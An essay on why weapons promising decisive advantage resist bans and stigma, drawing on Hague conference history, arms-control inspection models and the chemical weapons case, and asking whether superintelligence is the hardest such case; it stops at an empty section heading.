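# Why technologies that promise decisive strategic advantage resist stigma, and whether superintelligence is the hardest case

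## What does the claim that only useless weapons are banned say?

The uselessness claim is that states give up the weapons they can spare and keep the ones that win wars. It is one explanation for why the prohibitions on poison and blinding lasers have largely held, while attempts to stop the crossbow, the submarine and the bomber failed. The claim also matters for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because some people hope that the world will come to condemn building it. If states only renounce what they do not need, they seem especially unlikely to renounce a technology that many expect to bring dominance and great wealth.

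### Mahan, Royse and Watts

In 1899, at the first Hague peace conference, delegates of twenty-six countries considered a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against it. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* reprints the reasons Mahan sent home. He argued that no such shell was yet in practical use, so nobody could know whether it would decide battles or merely cause needless injury. He noted that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and everyone now used them without scruple. He also thought it made little sense to object to gas when all the delegates accepted blowing the bottom out of an ironclad at midnight and leaving four or five hundred men to drown. The conference adopted the ban anyway, but the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound its parties only in wars among themselves and ceased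 to apply once an outside power joined in.

Mahan argued that moral reproach does not keep a weapon out of use for long, which is a little different from saying that states ban only useless weapons. His government's doubts were closer to that claim. In his instructions to the delegation, the secretary of state questioned whether any agreement of this kind would survive the temptations of a real conflict. Holls (1900), a member of the same delegation, wrote in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that a state which agrees to limit its arms promises to be "more or less unready" in what may be a supreme crisis.

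M. W. Royse first made the full claim in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a legal study of whether states could restrict bombing from the air. Royse argued that no power in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. He explained this by the difference between law inside a state and rules between states. A sovereign limits clashing interests inside a state, but nobody has the power to do so between states, and each government guards its own defence. Conferences therefore succeed where they ask states to give up nothing that matters. By his account, they could abolish the soft-nosed bullet, poison and the dropping of bombs from free balloons, but they got nowhere with powder, guns or submarines.

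The 1899 votes support Royse's claim. When Russia and the Netherlands proposed to freeze the development of rifles and guns, most small states voted yes and the great powers, except Russia, voted no. On submarine torpedo boats the sides nearly reversed. Smaller navies defended a cheap weapon that could sink an expensive fleet, while Britain, Germany and Italy were willing to ban it if everyone else agreed. The small states seem to have voted for their own security both times, since humanitarian concern can hardly explain why they would restrict rifles but keep torpedo boats.

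*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) covers a longer record, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons. Watts, a law professor and reserve officer, is more careful than Royse. He writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important factor in whether states accept limits on a weapon, and that they have "rarely" given up a truly effective one for humanitarian reasons. He predicts that any new weapon with a war-winning capacity like that of nuclear weapons would probably resist regulation just as strongly.

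### The terms of the dispute

The claim that only useless weapons are banned belongs with realism, which explains states' actions by power, security and material interest. Realism's main rival here is constructivism, which holds that shared ideas and identities shape what states see as their interests. The two schools disagree about how much effect condemnation can have, so it helps to distinguish degrees of condemnation.

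A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states, written down or not. One example is the 1907 Hague rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. Stigma is stronger. It is shared condemnation that marks a technology, and whoever builds or uses it, as illegitimate. Admiral Arthur Wilson of the Royal Navy was trying to create a stigma in 1901 when, as the story goes, he called submarine warfare "un-English" and wanted captured crews hanged like pirates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) repeats the story and adds that the Royal Navy acquired its first submarine that same year and by 1914 had more of them than the German navy. A taboo is a prohibition so strong that governments hardly consider breaking it, whatever the gain.

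Military utility is what a weapon adds to a force's ability to win or deter, as judged by those who would use it. Its extreme is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A technology that promises such a lead is a hard case for constructivism, meaning a case where the theory is least likely to hold, so success there would count strongly in its favour. A taboo on a weapon every general wanted would be much stronger evidence for the power of ideas than a taboo on one no general wanted.

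### What makes a ban possible

Watts lists six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon, starting with effectiveness. Some weapons reach enemies that nothing else could, as burning fuel did with soldiers in fortified positions and aircraft did with targets behind the front. Others, such as the atomic bomb, can win the war outright. Campaigners have attacked incendiary weapons for decades because of the suffering they inflict, yet armies may still lawfully use them against enemy soldiers, and treaty law restricts them mainly where civilians are concentrated. Gas could also reach soldiers in trenches, but it lingered, cost more, took time to work and might blow back over the side that released it. Watts suspects that the bans on gas reflect these faults as much as any horror at its use.

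Disruptiveness, another of his traits, concerns who would lose from a new weapon. Powers that dominate with existing weapons often turn to law to keep their position. A medieval church council condemned the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, and Britain wanted to abolish the submarine, which threatened its fleet. These efforts have nearly always failed. Poison seems to be a counterexample, since it upset political orders through assassination and states still accepted a ban on it. Watts replies that poison never upset open battle. That may be right, but a theory that needs many such adjustments no longer predicts anything.

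Watts finds less support for novelty and deployment as predictors of whether states will restrict a weapon. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but refused them on nuclear weapons and submarines, so newness alone doesn't predict the outcome. Weapons that nobody has fielded do seem easier to renounce, as biological weapons were in 1925, though Watts calls the link tenuous. Another factor is medical compatibility, meaning whether army surgeons can treat the wounds a weapon causes. Fragments that don't show up on X-rays make the usual treatment ineffective, and states readily agreed to ban weapons designed to leave them.

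Notoriety, the last trait, is public disapproval, the closest thing in Watts's scheme to stigma. He grants that patient lobbying can bring states to accept limits even on an effective and widely deployed weapon. His example is landmines, though he notes that the United States, Russia and China have not accepted the prohibition. He understates the importance of this concession. If campaigners can win limits on an effective weapon, then uselessness is at most one way a weapon comes to be banned.

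Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, built on Watts's list and regrouped it under two conditions: arms control must be desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes, its harm to civilians, and the instability it brings. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them must agree. Like Watts, they rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit. But they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that no weapon with military value can be banned.

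The two accounts differ largely because they consider different factors. Watts concentrates on the weapon and its reception, and mostly leaves out verification and the number of countries involved, which Scharre and Lamberth include. They also emphasize reciprocity, arguing that soldiers in the heat of war hold back because they fear enemy reprisal and that international disapproval has little to do with it. This makes a weapon's usefulness harder to judge, because a weapon may be very useful to an army that alone possesses it and much less useful to one whose enemy will respond in kind.

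The two accounts disagree most about submarines and bombers. Royse argues that states failed to restrain these weapons because they were too useful. Scharre and Lamberth point to the form of the rules, which allowed the weapons against some targets and forbade them against others. Crews found such rules nearly impossible to follow in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have had a better chance, as with gas, where the rule was simple. This is speculative, and delegates who defended the submarine refused a complete ban both in 1899 and at the Washington conference of 1921–22. Royse's explanation is therefore stronger for submarines, though the question is more open for aircraft.

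### Three versions of the claim

People who say that "only useless weapons are banned" may mean any of three things, and evidence against one often leaves the others standing.

The mildest version of the claim is that states tend to find useless weapons easier to ban. Watts's review of past cases supports this much, and Scharre and Lamberth accept it, since they observe that most successful bans concern weapons that are not especially effective. A single counterexample would not refute this tendency. That would require showing that, among all the weapons states tried to ban, the valued ones ended up under lasting bans about as often as the others.

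The strict version of the claim is that states ban only useless weapons. Royse comes closest to it. One clear case of governments giving up a weapon that their armies valued would refute the strict version. To count, the ban must have changed behaviour, since a signature alone proves little. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful only when it restrains how states develop, stockpile, deploy or use a weapon, and they allow for some violations. Royse's claim is narrower than the strict version, because he denied only that any power had curbed an effective weapon *to its own disadvantage*. A ban that binds all rivals equally may put nobody at a disadvantage, in which case it could refute the strict version but not Royse's claim.

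The decisive version claims only that states cannot ban decisive weapons, which is Watts's forecast without the word "likely". It follows from the strict version but could be true even if the strict version is false. If armies really did give up landmines they valued, the strict version would be false, but states might still be unable to ban a weapon that could settle a war by itself. Refuting the decisive version takes a case in which leaders believed that a weapon might bring victory or dominance and renounced it anyway. Such cases are scarce, partly because decisive weapons are scarce, so the claim is hard to refute but also has little evidence behind it. Watts's example of a war-winning weapon is the nuclear one, and a rule drawn from so few instances deserves less confidence than his tone suggests.

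For superintelligence the decisive version carries the most weight. The tendency alone would only make a taboo less likely.

### The danger of circular reasoning

All three versions need evidence that a weapon was useless other than the fact that armies gave it up. Otherwise the argument is circular, because we would be inferring that the weapon was useless from armies giving it up, then explaining that they gave it up because it was useless. The claim would fit any possible history, so it could not explain why armies gave up some weapons and kept others.

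Royse runs this risk when he says that conferences fail wherever they touch "vital" interests and then adds that each government alone can say what is vital to it. If a refusal is the only sign that an interest was vital, the theory is empty. He mostly avoids this problem by quoting what delegates said. Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, told a sub-commission in June 1899 that where delegates had declined to impose a limit, they had wished to safeguard "efficacy". They accepted limits on methods that seemed needlessly cruel and unnecessary for efficiency, such as dropping explosives from balloons. Balloons drifted with the wind, and when the Austrians tried to bomb Venice with them in 1849, many blew back over Austrian lines. By 1907 airships and aeroplanes had begun to fly, and Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the first balloon ban, did not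 ratify its renewal. The uselessness claim passes a fair test here, because delegates thought balloons were of little military use before they banned bombing from them, and the ban ended as that opinion changed.

Judgements of a weapon's usefulness made after a ban are far less reliable. Once a ban takes hold, armies stop training with the weapon and engineers stop improving it, so it becomes inferior. A historian may then mistake this inferiority for the cause of the ban. People can also overrate a weapon in hindsight. The website The Trench recounts that, long after the First World War, advocates of chemical warfare insisted that gas would have proved its worth if stronger agents had reached the front in time. They built on Mahan's argument that future weapons might yet be decisive. Constructivists, for their own reasons, also dispute the verdict that gas did not work.

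From here on, the test is therefore what decision-makers thought the weapon was worth before the ban. The best evidence is what governments wrote for themselves and what they bought. Conference speeches are weaker evidence because delegates have reasons to shade them. At the Washington conference, the British delegation declared that submarines had little value for defence while it was trying to ban them, and submarines threatened British battleships. Admiral Wilson's outburst of 1901 would also mislead anyone who did not look at the Royal Navy's submarine orders.

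Officials on the same side may also disagree. Andrew White, who led the American delegation in 1899, wrote in his diary that he was not satisfied with its vote on gas, but felt that a layman could do little against the foremost naval and military experts. Sometimes nobody knew how useful a weapon was, as Mahan said of gas shells, and a ban on a weapon of unknown value neither supports nor refutes the strict version of the claim. The date of the ban also matters. Governments prohibited the use of gas in 1899, prohibited it again in 1925 after four years of using it, and outlawed its possession in 1993, and their generals thought differently of it each time.

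## Why would a decisive advantage defeat a stigma?

The uselessness claim describes a pattern in past bans, and realists need a reason to expect the same pattern with new technologies. Their main reason is that the more valuable a weapon is, the more a state risks by giving it up, and that risk can far exceed any harm from condemnation. A valuable technology also gains defenders in armies and firms, brings its owners admiration, and appeals to the powerful states that most influence international norms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues instead that states often fail to limit weapons because the inspections that would prove compliance would also expose military secrets.

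### How value works against condemnation

Giving up a weapon is risky because a rival may keep it. A state that alone gives up a slightly better rifle fights at a small disadvantage, but a state that alone gives up a weapon promising a decisive strategic advantage may lose its independence. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book about arms control between adversaries, makes the general point that a state that wrongly expects restraint and fails to match its rival can end up worse off than if it had paid to arm.

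Condemnation also harms a state, but the harm is usually limited. Other governments can protest, restrict trade or refuse alliances, and a government's own citizens can turn against it. Most governments survive this, and countries that impose sanctions lose trade themselves and often tire of it. A state that had achieved dominance might also be able to silence its critics. Still, the harm can be severe. Between 1990 and 2003 the United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, bombed it and overthrew its government, and Coe and Vaynman think it did so largely to end Iraq's pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The punishment was this severe because a superpower felt threatened, which is different from moral disapproval, and nobody could have punished the United States in the same way.

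Valuable technologies also acquire defenders. Officers make careers in the units that use a weapon and firms employ people to produce it, so both know what they would lose from a ban. Members of the public who disapprove are more numerous, but each has less at stake and less reason to organise. In the mid-1980s, for example, Soviet leaders concluded that their military resisted foreign inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how the civilian uses of technology affect arms control, reports that industry pressed for limits on inspection during the talks on the 1993 chemical weapons ban, to protect its trade secrets. Governments concluded a treaty in both cases, so these examples show only that organised interests can delay or weaken an agreement. Insiders also sometimes oppose a new weapon, as British admirals did with the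 submarine.

Prestige, the opposite of stigma, is shared admiration that raises the standing of whoever has a technology. Because both depend on the opinion of others, prestige can cancel stigma without any change in what the technology does. The first satellites could perform only a few tasks, yet Vaynman and Volpe describe their civilian functions as prestigious. Technologies that promise dominance are likely to bring prestige because they are hard to build and few countries have them. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. The importance of prestige is hard to measure, however, because a government that wants a weapon for its power will often boast about it too. Restraint can also bring prestige if enough countries admire it.

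Finally, norms spread partly because powerful states promote them. A great power can offer aid or protection only to governments that adopt its preferred rule. These powers are usually the ones that could build a decisive technology, so they have little reason to promote a stigma against it unless they already have it and want to keep others from getting it. Vaynman and Volpe note that some scholars think the superpowers colluded in creating the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and coerced other states into joining. Others emphasise the concessions that weaker states won in return. Powerful states don't always decide which norms succeed. Britain couldn't get the submarine abolished, and campaigners won the landmine ban without the largest military powers. But neither case involved a decisive weapon, and a stigma against one would do little if the few states able to build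 it didn't accept the stigma.

### A two-state example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two equally matched states must each decide whether to build a weapon, without seeing what the other decides. V is the gain from building alone, L is the loss if only the rival builds, and S is the cost of stigma to any state that builds. If both build or both abstain, they remain at parity, which counts as zero. The first state's results are then:

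| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | V − S | −S |
| State abstains | 0 | −L |

Let q be the state's belief, as a probability, that its rival will abstain. Building is then worth qV − S on average, and abstaining is worth −(1 − q)L. The state builds if the first is larger, which means if

qV + (1 − q)L > S.

Suppose V and L are both 2 and S is 5. The left side is 2 whatever the state believes about its rival, so the state abstains. If V and L are both 100 and S is still 5, the left side is 100 whatever q is, so the state builds. The condemnation is as harsh as before, but it is now small compared with what the weapon could do.

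Beliefs about the rival matter when V and L differ. A state with no ambition to dominate, for which V is 2 and L is 100, will build unless it is about 97% sure that its rival won't. Its fear of falling behind is enough to defeat the stigma, even though it would gain almost nothing from being ahead. An aggressive state, with V at 100 and L at 2, will build if it sees more than about a 3% chance that its rival will abstain. A promise of restraint from the rival, if believed, would therefore make the fearful state less likely to build and the aggressive state more likely to.

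If both states build, each ends up at −5, although both would have had zero by abstaining. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) calls such situations structural tragedies, in which each actor does better by defecting, all would do better if everyone cooperated, and enforcement is difficult. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure in a more severe form than past cases of arms control. That claim depends on how well the example describes real states, and two of the example's assumptions are open to doubt.

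The example assumes that the penalty from stigma, S, stays at 5 as the weapon becomes more powerful. But people may be more horrified by a weapon that could end a nation than by a nastier bullet. If S rose in proportion to V, it would be 250 in the second case, and the state would abstain. The realist argument therefore requires condemnation to grow more slowly than value, which is plausible but needs evidence. A constructivist could also object that a government bound by a taboo would never weigh stigma against gains at all. Stigma might also lower V, if a government came to see dominance by such means as worthless or shameful. Because the example excludes these possibilities, it can explain why a weak stigma fails but can't prove that a taboo is impossible. It also omits the danger that the technology might harm its builder, a central worry about superintelligence.

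The other doubtful assumption is that each state decides without seeing what the other does. Suppose each could see the other start building and match it in time. Neither could then expect to gain 100 by building alone, because the rival would restore parity. A state that built would end up at −5, while one that abstained would stay at zero. Both would therefore abstain, so the realist result seems to depend on secrecy, or on building too fast for a rival to catch up.

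### The trouble with inspection

Coe and Vaynman note that arming is expensive, and that rivals who both arm may end up with about the same balance of power as if neither had. The usual explanation for why they arm anyway is that each fears the other would secretly cheat on an agreement not to. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can dispel the fear by letting its rival inspect it. They try to explain why states so seldom allow this.

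In the model, two states divide something both want, such as disputed territory, over many rounds. State B can try to arm, and state A can tolerate this or respond with something costly, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. In each round A offers B a share, and B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone knows. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a war.

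Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and invests in arms, since a stronger B can demand a larger share. In a deal, A offers B a better share in return for restraint and withdraws it if B cheats. There is something to offer because the two sides save the costs of arming and conflict. Call this joint saving R, and let G be what B would gain by arming successfully rather than being punished. Leaving aside the discount on later rounds, B will comply with a deal if

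(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the largest reward A could give B, multiplied by the chance that B would lose it by cheating. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. A more valuable weapon makes G larger, so A needs better monitoring before it can rely on B.

The deal therefore requires a minimum level of monitoring, but there is also a maximum. If inspectors could learn too much, A would rather use the information to attack or outbuild B than keep the deal, so B will refuse to let them in. The two sides can agree only when the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

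If inspections revealed whether B was arming and nothing else, a deal would always be possible in this model, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive capability and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off when B broke the deal than if they had never made one, and both would save money until then. This contradicts the decisive version of the uselessness claim.

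The result assumes that each round is short, so B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react, and that conflict always destroys something, so avoiding it always leaves a saving to share. These assumptions might not hold for every technology. A technology that took its owner from parity to dominance in one step, with hardly any fighting, would make both less plausible. The weapon's value does matter a great deal when inspectors learn secrets. A more valuable weapon raises the minimum level of monitoring and lowers the maximum, because B is more tempted to expel the inspectors and arm openly.

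### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their account on three arms competitions. In one, Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat, since both Saddam Hussein and the Americans expected nuclear weapons to transform its position. American intelligence couldn't reliably catch cheating. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and parts of the weapons effort came to light afterwards only because Saddam's son-in-law defected. Intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, but the sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction took place at such sites. American officials concluded that Iraq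 was hiding weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

This case is good evidence that fear of exposure can prevent a deal even when there is nothing to hide. It is weaker evidence that Iraq would otherwise have renounced these weapons for good, since Saddam's government planned to resume its programmes after sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships and other large warships but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Warships took years to build in open yards, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long, so the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. The great powers knew that inspection could work, since inspectors had policed German aviation after 1918. But Britain refused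 to be inspected itself, partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that inspection would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The naval treaties are evidence against the claim that states never limit weapons they value, since battleships were central to naval power. They are weaker evidence against Royse's narrower claim, because they capped the fleets of all the parties. They abolished no one's fleet, and Germany and Japan later abandoned them. The treaties show that states can slow a race in valued weapons when cheating is visible, which is much less than a ban.

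The CIA noted in a 1951 report that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but disclose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of negotiations. In the first, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. In the second, negotiations on intermediate-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s, when the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept these terms themselves. In later talks, they proposed a sensor at a single factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987 eliminating this whole class of land-based missiles.

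The 1987 treaty is the strongest of the three cases, because the same two rivals first failed to limit a weapon and then succeeded. But the Soviet leadership also changed in between, so inspection can't be the whole explanation. Vaynman's book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval inside a country makes its rivals unsure what it wants. A state that was sure its enemy would cheat may then risk a deal, but only with intensive monitoring. The two-state example supports that condition. If V is 2 and L is 100, raising q from 10% to 50% doesn't stop the state from building.

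Inspection can also come to seem less dangerous. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that early Soviet leaders feared openness partly because it might make their own citizens doubt the system, a worry that mattered less by the mid-1980s. They also suggest having an international agency carry out inspections, provided that both sides trust it to detect violations and keep secrets. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq suggests that such trust is hard to earn.

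### Technologies with civilian uses

Most military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian applications. Vaynman and Volpe ask why this prevents some agreements and not others. They distinguish between how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely a technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. A technology whose uses look alike requires closer inspection. Inspection is more dangerous when the technology is widespread, because inspectors see much more than what they came to check.

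A study of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves found that agreements were easiest when a technology had few uses and its military and civilian forms were easy to tell apart, as with long-range missiles from about 1970. Nearly all attempts at agreement failed for widespread technologies whose military and civilian forms were hard to tell apart. The study calls this group the "dead zone", and it includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. Soviet and American negotiators tried repeatedly between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration judged that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would endanger American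 secrets.

Nuclear technology falls between these extremes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders must inspect closely. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections. If they are right, even an enormously powerful technology can be controlled, although this arrangement polices the states without nuclear weapons and leaves the original nuclear powers armed.

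Vaynman and Volpe offer another explanation for the success of SALT I. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was placing its military missiles in underground silos and launching its space rockets from well-known sites above ground, so the two no longer looked alike. They argue that this difference mattered independently of better satellites. The two changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

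The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their account because states had no reliable way to verify it. That seems hasty, because their account explains why the treaty lacked working verification but not why governments signed a ban they couldn't check. Either governments thought they were giving up little, as the uselessness claim implies, or condemnation of disease as a weapon had some effect of its own.

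### Where the explanations disagree

The uselessness claim and the inspection account often predict the same thing, and only some cases can tell them apart.

| | Monitoring is easy | Monitoring is hard |
|---|---|---|
| High value | Uselessness claim: no lasting ban. Coe and Vaynman: agreement likely | Both: agreement unlikely |
| Low value | Both: agreement possible | Uselessness claim: ban possible. Vaynman and Volpe: agreement unlikely |

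Valued weapons that are easy to monitor are the most informative cases. States agreed to limit battleships and long-range missiles, as the inspection account predicts, but the limits mostly preserved the balance between rivals and left large arsenals in place. The 1987 treaty went further by eliminating a class of missiles, though both sides kept others that could reach the same targets. States did not give up a decisive weapon entirely in any of these cases, so the cases count more against the strict version of the uselessness claim than against the decisive version.

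Low-value weapons that are hard to monitor are less informative than they seem. States have little temptation to cheat over a nearly worthless weapon, so little monitoring is needed in Coe and Vaynman's model, and a weapon nobody wants needs no treaty. Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone is more useful evidence. They observe that states' unwillingness to limit advantageous technology doesn't easily explain failures where restraint would have served both sides, as with expensive or destabilising weapons. Both superpowers recognised that a race in anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely, but they still couldn't agree on limits. A realist might answer that each side privately valued these weapons more than it admitted, but that answer is circular without evidence from before the talks.

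Stigma also depends on monitoring, which both accounts tend to leave out. Others can condemn a state for building a weapon only if they find out. In the two-state example, if a secret programme has only a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected penalty from stigma falls from 5 to 1, and a state gains by building even a weapon worth 2. Better monitoring would strengthen a stigma as well as a treaty.

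Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, and to spread so widely through the economy and the armed forces that states will refuse to open it to inspectors. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, and accept that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A rule against building superintelligence would be much narrower than one covering all military AI, and might be easier to monitor. But for a technology that could bring dominance, responding after a violation may be too late.

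## Were chemical weapons banned because they did not work?

Poison gas is the best-known test of the claim that weapons are banned because they are useless. Armies used it on a vast scale between 1915 and 1918, so there is evidence of what it could do, and nearly every government has since renounced it. Realists think armies gave it up because it was a poor weapon. Constructivists think that generals often wanted it, but that condemnation kept it from becoming an ordinary weapon.

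### Why modern armies gain little from gas

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a 2020 essay on the blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux argues that the major armies gave up gas, like zeppelin bombers, because it doesn't work in the kind of war they fight. He draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea that the firepower of the First World War split the world's armies into two types. Some learned to hide, spread out and move fast, so that they could attack faster than the defender could respond. This "modern system" needs expensive vehicles and radios, long training, and junior officers trusted to make decisions. Armies without these things fall back on trenches, sieges and massed assaults, which Devereaux calls the static system. When the two met in Iraq in 1991, the American-led coalition lost 292 dead in battle and Iraq lost more than 25,000.

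Devereaux thinks gas offers a modern-system army very little. Protection against it is cheap. He estimates that a good mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, compared with around $700 for a rifle, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also takes tons to work in the open. When members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed 12 people, and an army can't count on its enemy being so crowded together. Most nerve agents are also expensive and spoil in storage. Mustard gas keeps well, but it lingers on the ground, where it blocks the army that fired it as well as the enemy.

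Devereaux accepts that gas kills, but he thinks a ton of it is no more useful to a commander than a ton of explosives against a well-equipped enemy. It might be more useful against a poorly equipped one, but a modern-system army already beats such enemies without it. That leaves weak armies fighting other weak armies, and he finds most later uses of gas there, as in Syria's civil war, where the government lacked modern bombs and the people it attacked lacked masks.

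His best evidence is that governments are selective about which weapons they give up. The United States and Russia have refused to join the treaty against landmines, yet they agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. By 2020 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia claimed to have finished. Neither could quickly rebuild these arsenals in a war. If the two governments were acting out of horror at cruel weapons, it is hard to see why they would reject the landmine treaty.

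Devereaux is less convincing on the Second World War. He argues that the main powers were fighting for survival, so none of them would have held back a weapon it thought could win. He doubts that Stalin would have hesitated out of conscience, or even fear of escalation, with the German army outside Moscow. But he is inferring what governments thought of gas from the fact that they didn't use it, which is the circular reasoning described earlier. His argument also shows at most that nobody thought gas would win the war, and armies use many weapons that don't win wars.

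### What gas did between 1915 and 1918

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine, and the wind carried the gas over the Allied trenches. Many defenders panicked and the line broke, but the German command had treated the attack as a diversion and had no reserves ready to follow up. Within weeks the Allies had crude masks. The Germans began using phosgene that December, but the British already had a better mask. In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which burns exposed skin and can injure people days after an attack, so a mask was no longer enough.

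Commanders sometimes expected too much of gas. Before the battle of Loos in September 1915, Douglas Haig, who commanded the British First Army, wrote that with gas "decisive results were to be expected" and that the attack should not go ahead without it. The gas hung around the British trenches over part of the front. In the first three days it injured more than 2,600 of Haig's own men, though it killed only seven.

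Nobody has exact figures for gas casualties in the First World War. *Gas Warfare*, the historian Thomas Faith's entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, gives totals only for four countries with dependable records. *Poison Gases in the First World War*, a page on the teaching website Spartacus Educational, has a fuller table that also lists deaths but is less reliable.

| | Killed and injured (1914-1918-online) | Killed and injured (Spartacus Educational) | Deaths (Spartacus Educational) |
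|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (with its empire in the last two columns) | 186,000 | 188,706 | 8,109 |
| France | 130,000 | 190,000 | 8,000 |
| Germany | 107,000 | 200,000 | 9,000 |
| United States | 73,000 | 72,807 | 1,462 |

The two sources give very different figures for Germany, but by the second set only 2% to 5% of these casualties died. The same table gives Russia 475,000 casualties and 56,000 deaths, or about 12%. Historians dispute the Russian numbers, but a higher death rate is plausible because Russian soldiers got good masks late and often got too few of them. That fits Devereaux's point about protection.

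A weapon with a low death rate can still be useful, since a man in hospital can't fight. According to the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Gas Warfare in World War I*, gas caused 70,522 American casualties, about 31% of the army's total, and 1,221 of these men died. But Faith (2015), in *Doughboys and Gas*, concludes that gas never clearly decided a battle in the last year of the war. L. F. Haber, whose father Fritz had directed the attack at Ypres, judged gas a failure in his history of the gas war, because it complicated the fighting without transforming it as tanks and aircraft did.

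Those judgments came later. By the armistice, about half of Germany's artillery shells contained gas, as did 35% of France's, 25% of Britain's and 20% of America's, and all four armies planned to fire more gas in 1919. These choices show that generals in 1918 considered gas useful, even though it had not broken the deadlock.

### The bans of the 1920s

The political scientist Richard Price makes the main case against the realist answer. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013), an article that reprints parts of his 1997 book on the chemical weapons taboo, points out that soldiers grudgingly got used to gas as the First World War went on. Some veterans even defended it. In 1926 the American Legion declared that gas was among the most humane weapons of the war and the most effective at ending one. This suggests that many people who had experienced gas did not see it as naturally more horrible than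 other weapons.

Price explains the ban largely by a series of accidents. In his account, the delegates at The Hague banned gas shells in 1899 because nobody had any and the matter seemed unimportant. Gas was therefore already illegal when it first appeared, so people argued about any use of it, even against soldiers. Other weapons caused outrage only when armies used them against civilians or the wounded.

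Price and Tannenwald (1996) recount in *Norms and Deterrence* that after the First World War, chemical companies and gas officers in Britain and America exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, the companies to win tariffs and the officers to keep their departments. This frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on its use anyway. Citing the US Navy's advisers, Price and Tannenwald add that American officials knew their country would give up a material advantage.

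That is a problem for Royse's claim that no power had ever curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. But the sacrifice was small. The Washington treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and never ratified it. Diplomats based the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on the treaty's gas clause, but the Protocol banned only using gas, not making or storing it. Most countries also reserved the right to use gas against anyone who broke the rule, so the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The United States, which had led the effort, didn't join until 1975.

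### Caves in the Pacific

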